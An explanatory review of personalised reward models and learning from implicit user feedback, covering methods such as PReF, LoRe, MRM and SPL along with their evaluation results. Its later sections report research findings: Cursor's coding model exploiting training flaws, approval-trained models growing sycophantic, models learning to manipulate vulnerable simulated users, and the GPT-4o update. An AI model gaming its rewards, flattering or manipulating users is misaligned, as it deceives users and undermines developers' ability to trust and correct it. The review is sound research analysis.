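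The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. With 420 independent judgements, chance alone would give a margin of about 4.5 points either way. The actual margin is twice that, which fits the large differences between volunteers. Some preferred the personalised answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. (The chart of individual results shows 25 people rather than 28, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

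This is good evidence that the volunteers preferred the revised answers, but weaker evidence that personalisation was the reason. Every personalised answer was a revision of the default one, and some revisions may have been improvements for anyone. The volunteers also had similar backgrounds and may have shared tastes that GPT-4o's default style didn't suit. Showing each volunteer some answers tailored to someone else would have been a useful control. If those had also won 60% of the time, most of the benefit would not have come from tailoring answers to the individual.

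PReF learned its seven bases, which are qualities including length, formality and humour, entirely from the artificial users played by a language model. This makes the result more impressive in one respect, because PReF used the same bases to learn the preferences of real people.

### Learning from people who answered different questions

PReF's table requires different users to judge the same comparisons, which rarely happens in ordinary use. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by starting from an existing reward model that converts each answer into 4,096 numbers. It then learns a linear formula that turns those numbers into a few base scores. The formula applies to any text, so users can contribute to the same base scores without having seen the same answers.

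LoRe fits the formula and the users' weights together, and for a new user it fits only the weights. It requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the learned rewards. This rules out the weight of −0.5 in the earlier example. LoRe could represent that user only if it had learned a separate reward for plain language.

*Meta Reward Modeling* (MRM) uses the same kind of weighted sum. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) also train the starting weights, because an estimate based on only a few answers depends heavily on where it starts. For each user in training, the program takes one small step from the shared starting weights to fit a tenth of that user's comparisons, then checks how well the adjusted weights predict the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the two base functions to improve those predictions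 after a single step.

MRM also gives more influence to users whose choices it predicts badly. Each user's loss counts in proportion to $\sigma\big((L-\tau)/0.5\big)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\tau$ is a threshold that half the users exceed. A user whose loss is 0.3 above the threshold gets a factor of 0.65, and one whose loss is 0.3 below it gets 0.35.

### Real people are harder to predict

Both methods have been tested on PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants chose between answers in their own conversations, so the choices are real, but each person made only a few. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of people whose data it had not used to learn the bases. "Shared model" is an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's labels.

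| Test | Who made the choices | Comparisons per new user | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | Mixtures of ten reward models | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | Paid raters | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| MRM, Reddit summaries | Paid raters | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| LoRe, PRISM | PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe, PRISM, rerun by Cai and colleagues | PRISM participants | half of each person's data | 64.2% | 63.1% |
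| MRM, PRISM | PRISM participants | half of each person's data | 64.2% | 64.9% |

In the PersonalLLM test, every artificial user's preferences are a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores. LoRe assumes exactly this structure, so the result shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but doesn't show that real people's preferences fit the assumption.

The results on PRISM conflict. Bose and colleagues report a ten-point gain from LoRe, but when Cai and colleagues ran it on the same data, it did slightly worse than the shared model. Each team averaged over 20 random splits of the participants, and each found its own method best. The results differ partly because the shared model was three points more accurate in Cai and colleagues' study. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports about 63% accuracy for a fine-tuned reward model on its version of PRISM, which also suggests that Bose and colleagues'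 shared model was a little weak.

A ten-point gain from four comparisons would be surprising. At the earlier estimate of 0.28 bits per comparison, four comparisons provide about 1.1 bits, barely enough to tell two kinds of user apart. Such a large gain would require participants to fall into a few sharply different groups, and other methods' results on PRISM show no sign of that. The smaller gains seem more believable until someone explains the difference in results.

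The figures for MRM in the table use the same reward model as the shared baseline. Cai and colleagues' headline result of 65.2% for new users uses a newer reward model, so some of the extra accuracy comes from a better starting model and not from personalisation. On a like-for-like comparison, MRM makes about seven more correct predictions per thousand on PRISM. Neither study used the personal rewards to train or steer a language model, so they don't show whether users would notice a difference.

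Even a perfect personal model would make many wrong predictions, because people are inconsistent. If the 80% estimate from the repeated judgements described earlier applied here, no method could be much more than 80% accurate. That would leave about 15 points of possible improvement over the shared model, but some of it would come from judging quality better for everyone.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used PRISM, but their results come from role-played users. PRISM participants judged only their own conversations, so there was no shared table of ratings to factorise. The team instead had GPT-4o read participants' profiles and choose responses for them, with 50 simulated users for each of about 2,260 prompts. In these simulated choices, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after a user had answered five questions and 80.2% after ten. Choices a model makes from a short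 profile are probably more consistent than a person's and likely reflect simpler preferences.

Collecting the same table of about 110,000 choices from real people would not be expensive. At a minute per choice and $31 an hour, it would take about 1,830 hours and cost around $57,000. Shenfeld and colleagues call such a dataset an important goal.

### Hidden codes that stop carrying information

VPL, short for variational preference learning, doesn't assume a weighted sum. One network, the encoder, reads a user's past comparisons and produces a hidden code $z$, a list of numbers meant to summarise the user's preferences. The reward model then reads this code along with the prompt and answer. Training aims to maximise

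$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{user's choice}\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\text{user})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The encoder produces a range of plausible codes, $q(z\mid\text{user})$, rather than a single one. The KL penalty keeps that range close to a standard bell curve so that the encoder doesn't memorise a few noisy choices.

But the optimiser can easily reduce the penalty to zero by giving every user the same bell curve. The code then contains no information about the user, so the reward model learns to ignore it and the system becomes an ordinary shared reward model. This is called *posterior collapse*. It can happen because the text of the answers already allows fairly good predictions, while the code is noisy early in training.

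In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested for collapse by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. In a working encoder, the centre of the code's range changed sign and its width stayed the same, while in a collapsed encoder neither changed.

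Their method, SPL, makes this test part of the training by adding a loss that pushes the two centres in opposite directions and keeps the widths equal. It also uses a more flexible distribution for the code and lets the code influence the score more when the preference signal is strong. In the experiments, each constructed user cared about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and GPT-4's scores determined their choices. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter model.

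| Users in the data | Shared model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four types of user, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength that Kim and Kim tried and predicted no better than the shared model. SPL never collapsed. With two types, VPL did not collapse in the run shown here, and 91% of the numbers in its code varied between users. But it was only 0.1 points more accurate than the shared model, so a code can carry information about users without improving predictions much.

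Cai and colleagues found no benefit from VPL for new users when they tested it on the choices of real PRISM participants. Its accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 64.2% for the shared model. Collapse is a plausible reason, but they didn't test for it.

### What the theory proves

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove that shared bases can reduce how many answers a new user has to give. Suppose $N$ users each supply $n$ comparisons, and a new user then supplies $n$ as well. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the new user's policy falls short of the best one by at most about

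$$C\sqrt{\frac{k\,c}{N n}+\frac{k}{n}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of bases and $c$ measures how complicated the base functions can be. $C$ is larger when the answers people compared are unlike those the best policy would give. The term with $N$ comes from learning the bases, which all the users share. The other term, $k/n$, comes from learning the new user's weights, and other users' data can't reduce it.

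Without shared bases, the system would have to learn a weight for each of the $d$ features in the underlying model instead of one for each of the $k$ bases. When $d$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 6, that means 4,096 weights instead of 6. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a worst-case error below $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a constant factor. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers, and keeping the same guarantee with twice as many bases takes twice as many answers.

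The theorem cannot tell a developer whether 15 answers are enough, because its constants grow exponentially with the range of scores. It also depends on several assumptions:

- Every user's true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the same $k$ bases.
- The training users' weights are spread fairly evenly over all $k$ directions.
- Any two sets of bases that predict the data equally well are the same apart from a rotation.
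- There is enough data for averages in the sample to be close to the true ones.

The assumption of an even spread probably fails in real populations, since many people want similar things and a few want something unusual. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each user's reward model differs from a common starting point by the product of two small matrices, one shared and one personal. This method does not require exact shared bases, but its guarantee includes an extra error that depends on how diverse users' preferences are. On the Reddit summaries, it predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method tested.

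The training data should also come from many people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study how closely a model's error on its training data matches its error on the whole population. With $m$ raters who give $n$ labels each, the main part of their bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

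$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the error varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average error varies between people. More labels from the same raters reduce only the uncertainty caused by variation within each person. If $V_{\text{within}}=0.10$ and $V_{\text{between}}=0.02$, collecting 1,000 labels from ten raters gives a standard error of 0.046, and collecting 1,000 labels from 100 raters gives 0.017, with the labels split equally among raters in both cases.

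By this formula, a developer can best measure a model's error by collecting one label from each of as many raters as possible. One label per rater isn't enough to learn the bases, though, because a single choice can't show whether someone has unusual tastes or made a careless mistake. Barreto and colleagues also point out that if users mostly agree, a personal model may need more data than a shared one without performing any better.

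### Could a written profile do the same job?

Users can also tell the model what they want. PRISM's participants wrote instructions for their ideal assistant, such as a request to be honest and concise. Shenfeld and colleagues put these instructions in the prompt, and the model's responses beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's win rate of 76.7% after five answers from the user looks much better.

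But the comparison favours PReF. GPT-4o played each participant and made the choices using their full profile, which included their age, religion, job, values and ratings of what matters in an AI system, as well as the written instructions. PReF's five answers also came from GPT-4o in this role, so they could reveal preferences based on any part of the profile, while the prompted model had only the instructions. A fairer comparison would have given the prompted model the whole profile. It might well have won, since GPT-4o based its choices on that text.

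Cai and colleagues made the closest comparison on real choices. In one of their baselines, SynthesizeMe, a language model writes a description of a user from their past choices, and the description guides an AI judge. On new PRISM users, SynthesizeMe was right 63.4% of the time without further training and 64.5% with it. MRM reached 64.9% with the older reward model, and the shared model reached 64.2%. Because SynthesizeMe was slow, they tested it on only a quarter of each user's comparisons. With so little data per person, neither a written description nor learned weights made much difference.

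A system can also skip the description and put the user's past comparisons in the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models learn from such examples. They reversed the labels in the examples, so that the prompt described someone with the opposite preferences. Of the predictions that had been correct before the reversal, 86% stayed the same.

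The models did make some use of the examples. On the data with two types of user, one model's accuracy during training rose from 48% to 97% when it could see them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as what the user had asked about before, rather than which answers the user liked. Some predictions should stay the same after a reversal, since one answer may be better for everyone, but probably not 86% of them.

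Their solution, P-TTT, uses each comparison to adjust a small part of the reward model's weights:

$$W \leftarrow W+\eta\, v\,(k^{+}-k^{-})^{\top}$$

The vectors $k^{+}$ and $k^{-}$ represent the chosen and rejected answers inside the network, $v$ is a direction linked to higher scores, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. New answers that resemble the chosen one then tend to score higher. Reversing a label reverses the adjustment, so the adjustment always depends on which answer the user preferred. P-TTT was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods. However, the experiment used small models and simulated users, and current assistants may be much better at using examples in a prompt.

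Profiles have a clearer advantage when the useful information is a fact about the user, such as where they live, which a few comparisons would be very slow to reveal. In *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark with human annotations, a written profile in the prompt consistently worked better than no profile or notes retrieved from memory. For example, one user from Northeast China asked what to eat after skiing. The retrieved notes included a weight-loss diet but not where the user lived, so the answer didn't account for the cold or local food.

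Users can say in a sentence that they are nurses or want answers in Spanish, so the system can save comparisons for tastes that are hard to describe, such as how much warmth is too much. Nobody seems to have tested this division by giving one group of real users a few minutes to write instructions, giving another group the same time to compare answers, and then asking both groups to judge the results.

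### Users whose tastes the bases leave out

A personal reward can only combine the bases. Suppose the bases measure brevity and technical detail, but a user cares only about whether an answer names its sources. If naming sources is unrelated to both qualities, the user's choices look random, the weights stay near zero, and the system barely personalises its answers.

The problem is worse when the missing quality correlates with one of the bases. For example, if the answers with sources were also longer in the questions the user saw, the system treats the user's choices as a dislike of brevity and gives them long answers, with or without sources.

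More questions don't necessarily help. PReF chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about its existing weights, and no answer can add a missing one. The matrix $H$ also grows with every answer, even if the predictions are poor, so the estimated uncertainty falls even when the model of the user is wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why some of their volunteers were nearly indifferent to the personalised answers. Their bases covered only a small set of qualities, which may not have included what those people cared about.

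Adding bases is the natural remedy, but each one requires every new user to answer more questions. With 40 answers per user on the role-played PRISM data, PReF improved little beyond six bases. Cai and colleagues found that two were enough for MRM. These results don't show that people's tastes are simple, because the role-players worked from short profiles and the real participants made too few choices to reveal much more.

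Rare preferences are also hard to learn. SVD keeps the patterns that explain the most variation in the table, and a preference held by one user in a hundred explains very little. The extra influence that MRM gives to badly predicted users is meant to address this. On PRISM, it raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%.

Chance could produce figures below 50% even if the system has not learned these users' preferences backwards. If each user had ten test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each one, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would still average about 37%. A developer would need many more choices from each person to identify the users for whom the bases work poorly.

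The same problem makes it hard to check the fit for one user. A system could predict each new choice before the user makes it and count how often it is right. But over 15 choices, a system that only guessed would still get at least 10 right about 15% of the time.

One person may also want different things at different times. Someone might like short answers about code and long ones about a diagnosis. A fixed list of weights can handle this only if the bases treat the two subjects differently. *P-GenRM* instead infers a description of the user and a set of criteria for each situation. Cai and colleagues list changing preferences as a limitation of their method and note that existing datasets mostly record people's tastes at one point in time.

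A sensible safeguard is to start from the shared model and move away from it only as far as the user's answers justify. The penalty on large weights can do this if the weights measure departures from the shared reward rather than from zero. The user who wants sources would then get ordinary responses until they asked for sources directly.

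## Can ordinary use replace deliberate feedback from users?

People show what they want from an assistant without being asked when they fix a draft before sending it, tell the model that it misread the question, or tap a heart under an answer they like. This evidence of their preferences is called *implicit feedback*. Answering 10 to 20 questions for a personal reward model takes perhaps 10 to 20 minutes, whereas a tap takes a second and an edit takes no extra time, because the user needed the corrected text anyway.

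### How an edit or a complaint becomes a label

Reactions are the simplest case. The developer labels each answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't, then trains a model to predict the label.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit gives three training signals. If a user rewrites the opening of a drafted email, the edited version is an example to imitate. The edited and original versions also form a comparison, which can be used directly for DPO. Training can also try to reduce the number of changes the user makes. Imitation works best when the user fixed everything, while the comparison only assumes that the edit was an improvement. An unedited draft counts as zero changes, even if the user was simply in a hurry.

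A complaint tells the model what was wrong but doesn't supply a better answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, have the model write one. Suppose a user asks how to get into the habit of drawing every day, receives general encouragement, and replies asking for numbers and statistics. The method turns this reply into a comparison in five steps:

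1. A language model classifies the reply as a request for a better answer, not a new topic.
2. The model being trained rewrites its first answer to include what the user asked for.
3. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short description, called a persona. This one might mention a liking for figures and concrete evidence.
4. A reward model scores both answers with the persona in view, and the program discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower.
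5. DPO trains on the remaining pair, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the persona in the prompt.

The persona ties the comparison to this user. Training makes statistics more likely for people with similar descriptions, and one model can serve everyone.

The user never sees the rewrite, though, so labeling it as preferred is a guess. In the experiment, the users hadn't seen the original answers either. Their messages came from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from a small Llama model. A request for statistics probably still makes sense after a different answer, but a complaint about a specific mistake may not.

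Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. Their method, SDPO, shows the model the user's reply and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each piece of its original answer. The training signal for piece $y_i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $o$ is the reply and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets "yes" with an explanation, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first unwanted word from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is $\ln 0.1=-2.3$, and training makes that word less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

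### What the experiments improved

The early work on edits used simulated users. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, inferred the preferences behind a user's edits and applied them to later answers, with GPT-4 simulating the user. Misra and colleagues also simulated users, in two tasks adapted from that study. They trained separate policies on the different signals and used a bandit algorithm to favour whichever policy's answers needed the least editing, which generally worked better than relying on one signal.

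In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples from real use of Meta's chatbot. The model predicts whether a user will give an answer a heart, called a Love reaction. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy with this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the policy on at least a million live prompts each, but measured helpfulness and safety in offline tests.

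| Weight on Love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 Love reactions per million answers instead of 1,000. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the policy learned to add goodbyes, sometimes to every message. Its answers also became more cheerful, and reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The experiment shows that training can increase approval from real users, but not that the answers became more useful.

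Users have a stronger reason to judge code carefully. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor trains its coding model on programmers' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Even so, the model learned to exploit flaws in the training process. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected both problems.

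Training on recorded conversations has given mixed results. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly selected conversations, it reached only 50.7%, and a score for mathematics and coding fell slightly.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, then trained smaller models to imitate the rewrites. One model trained on WildChat scored 6.32 on a set of short questions, compared with 5.96 when it imitated new answers to randomly chosen prompts. But on longer, more detailed requests, it scored 31.8 with the rewrites and 56.2 with the new answers, possibly because a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows detailed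 instructions less closely.

Jin and colleagues tried to measure the benefit to individuals. For each of 100 WildChat users, an AI judge read the person's earlier conversations and predicted whether that person would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. With a persona in the prompt, the untrained model won 31.3% of the time, and the model trained on answers rewritten using the user's reply won 54.9%. But a model trained on answers rewritten without the reply won 47.3%, so the replies account for only about a third of the gain. Ten people also preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but they judged randomly chosen turns from other people's conversations.

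Real people did judge models trained on their own feedback in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), although that feedback was deliberate. The researchers brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated answers for the original dataset. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, and chose the best first answer:

| Model | Chosen as best |
|---|---|
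| Tuned on everyone's ratings, with a personal component | 31.8% |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra tuning | 22.0% |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, participants rated the personal model only 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Most of the benefit therefore came from other people's ratings. Putting personal information in the prompt did worse than no personalisation, largely because those answers were shorter.

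The next table shows whose feedback each study used and whether it tested the benefit to individuals.

| Study | Source of the feedback | Test of benefit to the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues; Misra and colleagues | Simulated users' edits | Simulated users only |
| Han and colleagues | Real users' reactions | None, average only |
| Jackson and colleagues | Real programmers' responses | None, average only |
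| Liu, Zhang and Choi | Real conversations | None, average only |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Real conversations for general training | Simulated users only |
| Jin and colleagues | Real users' messages, with new answers | AI judge, plus ten other people |
| Kirk and colleagues | Real people's deliberate ratings | The same people |

Results with simulated users look much better. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' test, a model adapting to a user who liked concise, casual answers beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 messages. But the same language model played the user and judged the answers, and the simulated user's preference stayed the same until the researchers reversed it. None of these studies shows that a real person's ordinary use made a model better for that person.

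### Who responds, and what silence means

About 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a Love reaction. At that rate, someone who reads 20 answers a day would leave one about every 50 days, far too rarely to train a personal model.

Follow-up messages are more common, but estimates of how many contain feedback differ. In a sample of 10,000 from WildChat, *WildReward* (2026) found that 17% expressed something negative and about 82% were neutral. Jin and colleagues' figures imply that about 36% of follow-ups ask for a better answer, a higher share partly because they also count users who clarify their original request. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model towards one user's preferences, acknowledges that a follow-up can be a correction or just the next step in the task. Automatic detection is also unreliable. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini look for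 feedback in whole conversations, it missed almost two-thirds of what people had found.

Silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is satisfied with an answer but doesn't copy it. Users are also more likely to react to some kinds of answer than others. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with answers about code and 60% with emotional support, but satisfied users leave a heart 0.05% of the time for code and 0.5% of the time for support. Hearts then appear on 0.045% of code answers and 0.3% of support answers, so emotional support looks almost seven times as good. To correct for this, the developer needs to know how often satisfied users react, which can't be determined from hearts alone. The developer would have to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, which is deliberate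 feedback.

Behaviour can also be a poor guide to what people say they prefer. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues recorded which of the four models each participant wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favourite inferred from these measures matched the participant's stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Training on even clear praise or criticism may reward the wrong behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising models for complying with harmful requests, and *WildReward* describes users complaining about justified refusals. Such cases are probably a small share of the data, since fewer than 3% of the answers in Liu, Zhang and Choi's sample were refusals. Users' approval of agreeable answers is probably a much more common problem.

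In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with three versions created by changing its instructions. One put accuracy before agreement, and two were more agreeable than the default. On a test where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accurate version scored 81.9%, the default 59.6% and the most agreeable 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 got feedback on emails from one. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although the final emails were about equally good with every version.

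However, the two agreeable versions did not get higher ratings than the default. Ratings like these would discourage a developer from making the model more candid, but wouldn't necessarily favour more flattery. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences. The accuracy scores also come from separate tests, so the studies don't show that people disliked being corrected on a fact.

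### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. It describes the ratings as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, likely amplified the shift. OpenAI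 calls this an early assessment. It does not attribute the problem to the ratings alone, and it gives no measurements of each change's effect.

A modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings reward scores it 2 points below. The candid answer is ahead by $0.8-0.4=0.4$ if the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings reward 0.2, but behind by 0.2 if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the first weights gives the candid answer about 55 times as often as the flattering one, while under the second it gives the flattering answer about seven times as often as the candid one.

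OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. The company tests updates on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like the new model, but measures of approval can't show that a model has become sycophantic. The only warning came from deliberate evaluation, in which some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

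These ratings were pooled across users, so ratings from people who disliked flattery could still count against it. If the reward were based only on the approval of one user who enjoys flattery, no one else's ratings would offset that preference.

### Mistakes, manipulation and privacy

A personal model can also learn a user's mistakes. Suppose the model correctly says that antibiotics don't cure colds, and the user insists that they do. If the model gives in when it sees this reply, SDPO lowers the probability of the correct statement, and the mistake can carry over into later conversations. The default model's low score under pressure suggests that giving in is common. But the published tests of SDPO's personalisation didn't include users with false beliefs, so nobody knows how often a personal model would learn them.

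*PRISM-X* provides some of the best measurements of what training on approval does. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI grader scored the two models trained on ratings 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for seeking a relationship with the user than the two that weren't. Participants rewarded both traits, even after the researchers adjusted for answer length. However, these figures combine the personal and pooled models, so they don't show whether personalisation increases either trait further.

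The consequences may be worst for a few people. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes reports of users who expressed fear about what they were experiencing, while the assistant kept affirming a delusional explanation. We can't tell from such reports how common this is or whether feedback caused it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used simulated users to test whether optimizing for feedback can produce harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. This could easily go unnoticed in average ratings. A model trained on feedback from one vulnerable person wouldn't need to learn which users to manipulate.

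In Google DeepMind's study *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from personalised or ordinary models every day for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. Five days is too short to rule out slower effects.

Personalisation also creates privacy risks. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to the prompt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell from a model's output that the prompt had included a particular fact, such as a pregnancy. The attack caught 1.7 times as many true cases as an earlier method based on an AI judge, at the same rate of false alarms. An email drafted by an assistant might therefore reveal to its recipient something the user never told them.

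Storing the information in the model's weights doesn't remove the privacy risk. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a simple test for whether a particular record was in a model's fine-tuning data, and concludes that earlier tests had understated this risk. A personal model that only its owner can query should be safer than a shared model trained on everyone's conversations.

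Many users would rather be asked for their preferences than have them inferred. Kirk and colleagues' participants gave methods based on explicit judgements or stated preferences an average acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences without asking.

### Rules that approval cannot override

One common proposal is to combine a personal reward with shared rules. Han and colleagues tested a mild version on the Meta chatbot by increasing the weight on Love reactions while keeping the weight on the safety reward fixed. Safety violations still rose from 11.4% to about 12.8%. Approval can outweigh safety even when the safety weight is fixed, so a fixed weight doesn't make safety a firm limit. Han and colleagues suggest counting the Love reward only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, but they left this for future work.

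A stricter rule would first exclude every answer that fails a shared check, then choose the remaining answer with the highest personal reward. Suppose an accurate answer has a personal score of 0.2 and an answer endorsing a false claim has 0.9. If accuracy adds 0.5 points in a weighted sum, the false answer still wins, 0.9 to 0.7. The stricter rule would exclude the false answer however much the user likes it, but only if the check catches it. Sycophancy is hard to check for because the user is sometimes right.

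Other proposals change the training data. Jin and colleagues use a reward model to filter out poor rewrites. Without filtering, the gain in their user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5, so raw complaints need an independent check. The test measured answer quality, not safety. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest including shared principles when the model rereads its answer in light of the user's reply, but have not tested this. Williams and Carroll tested further safety training and AI judges that filter out manipulative answers. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

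*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a rule that training must not make a model agree with users more than it did before. Among the policies that meet this rule, the method looks for the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. This would leave any existing sycophancy in place. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, the default model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the version told to put accuracy first.

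Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Expert testers can try one shared model, but not a separate version for every user. A developer could instead give each personal version the same set of questions containing false claims, and return the user to the shared model if their version agreed with those claims more often than the shared model did.

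An assistant could also use implicit feedback to decide when to ask the user a question. After a user shortens three emails in a row, it could ask whether they want shorter emails from now on. Answering would take a few seconds, and the developer would no longer have to guess what the edits meant.
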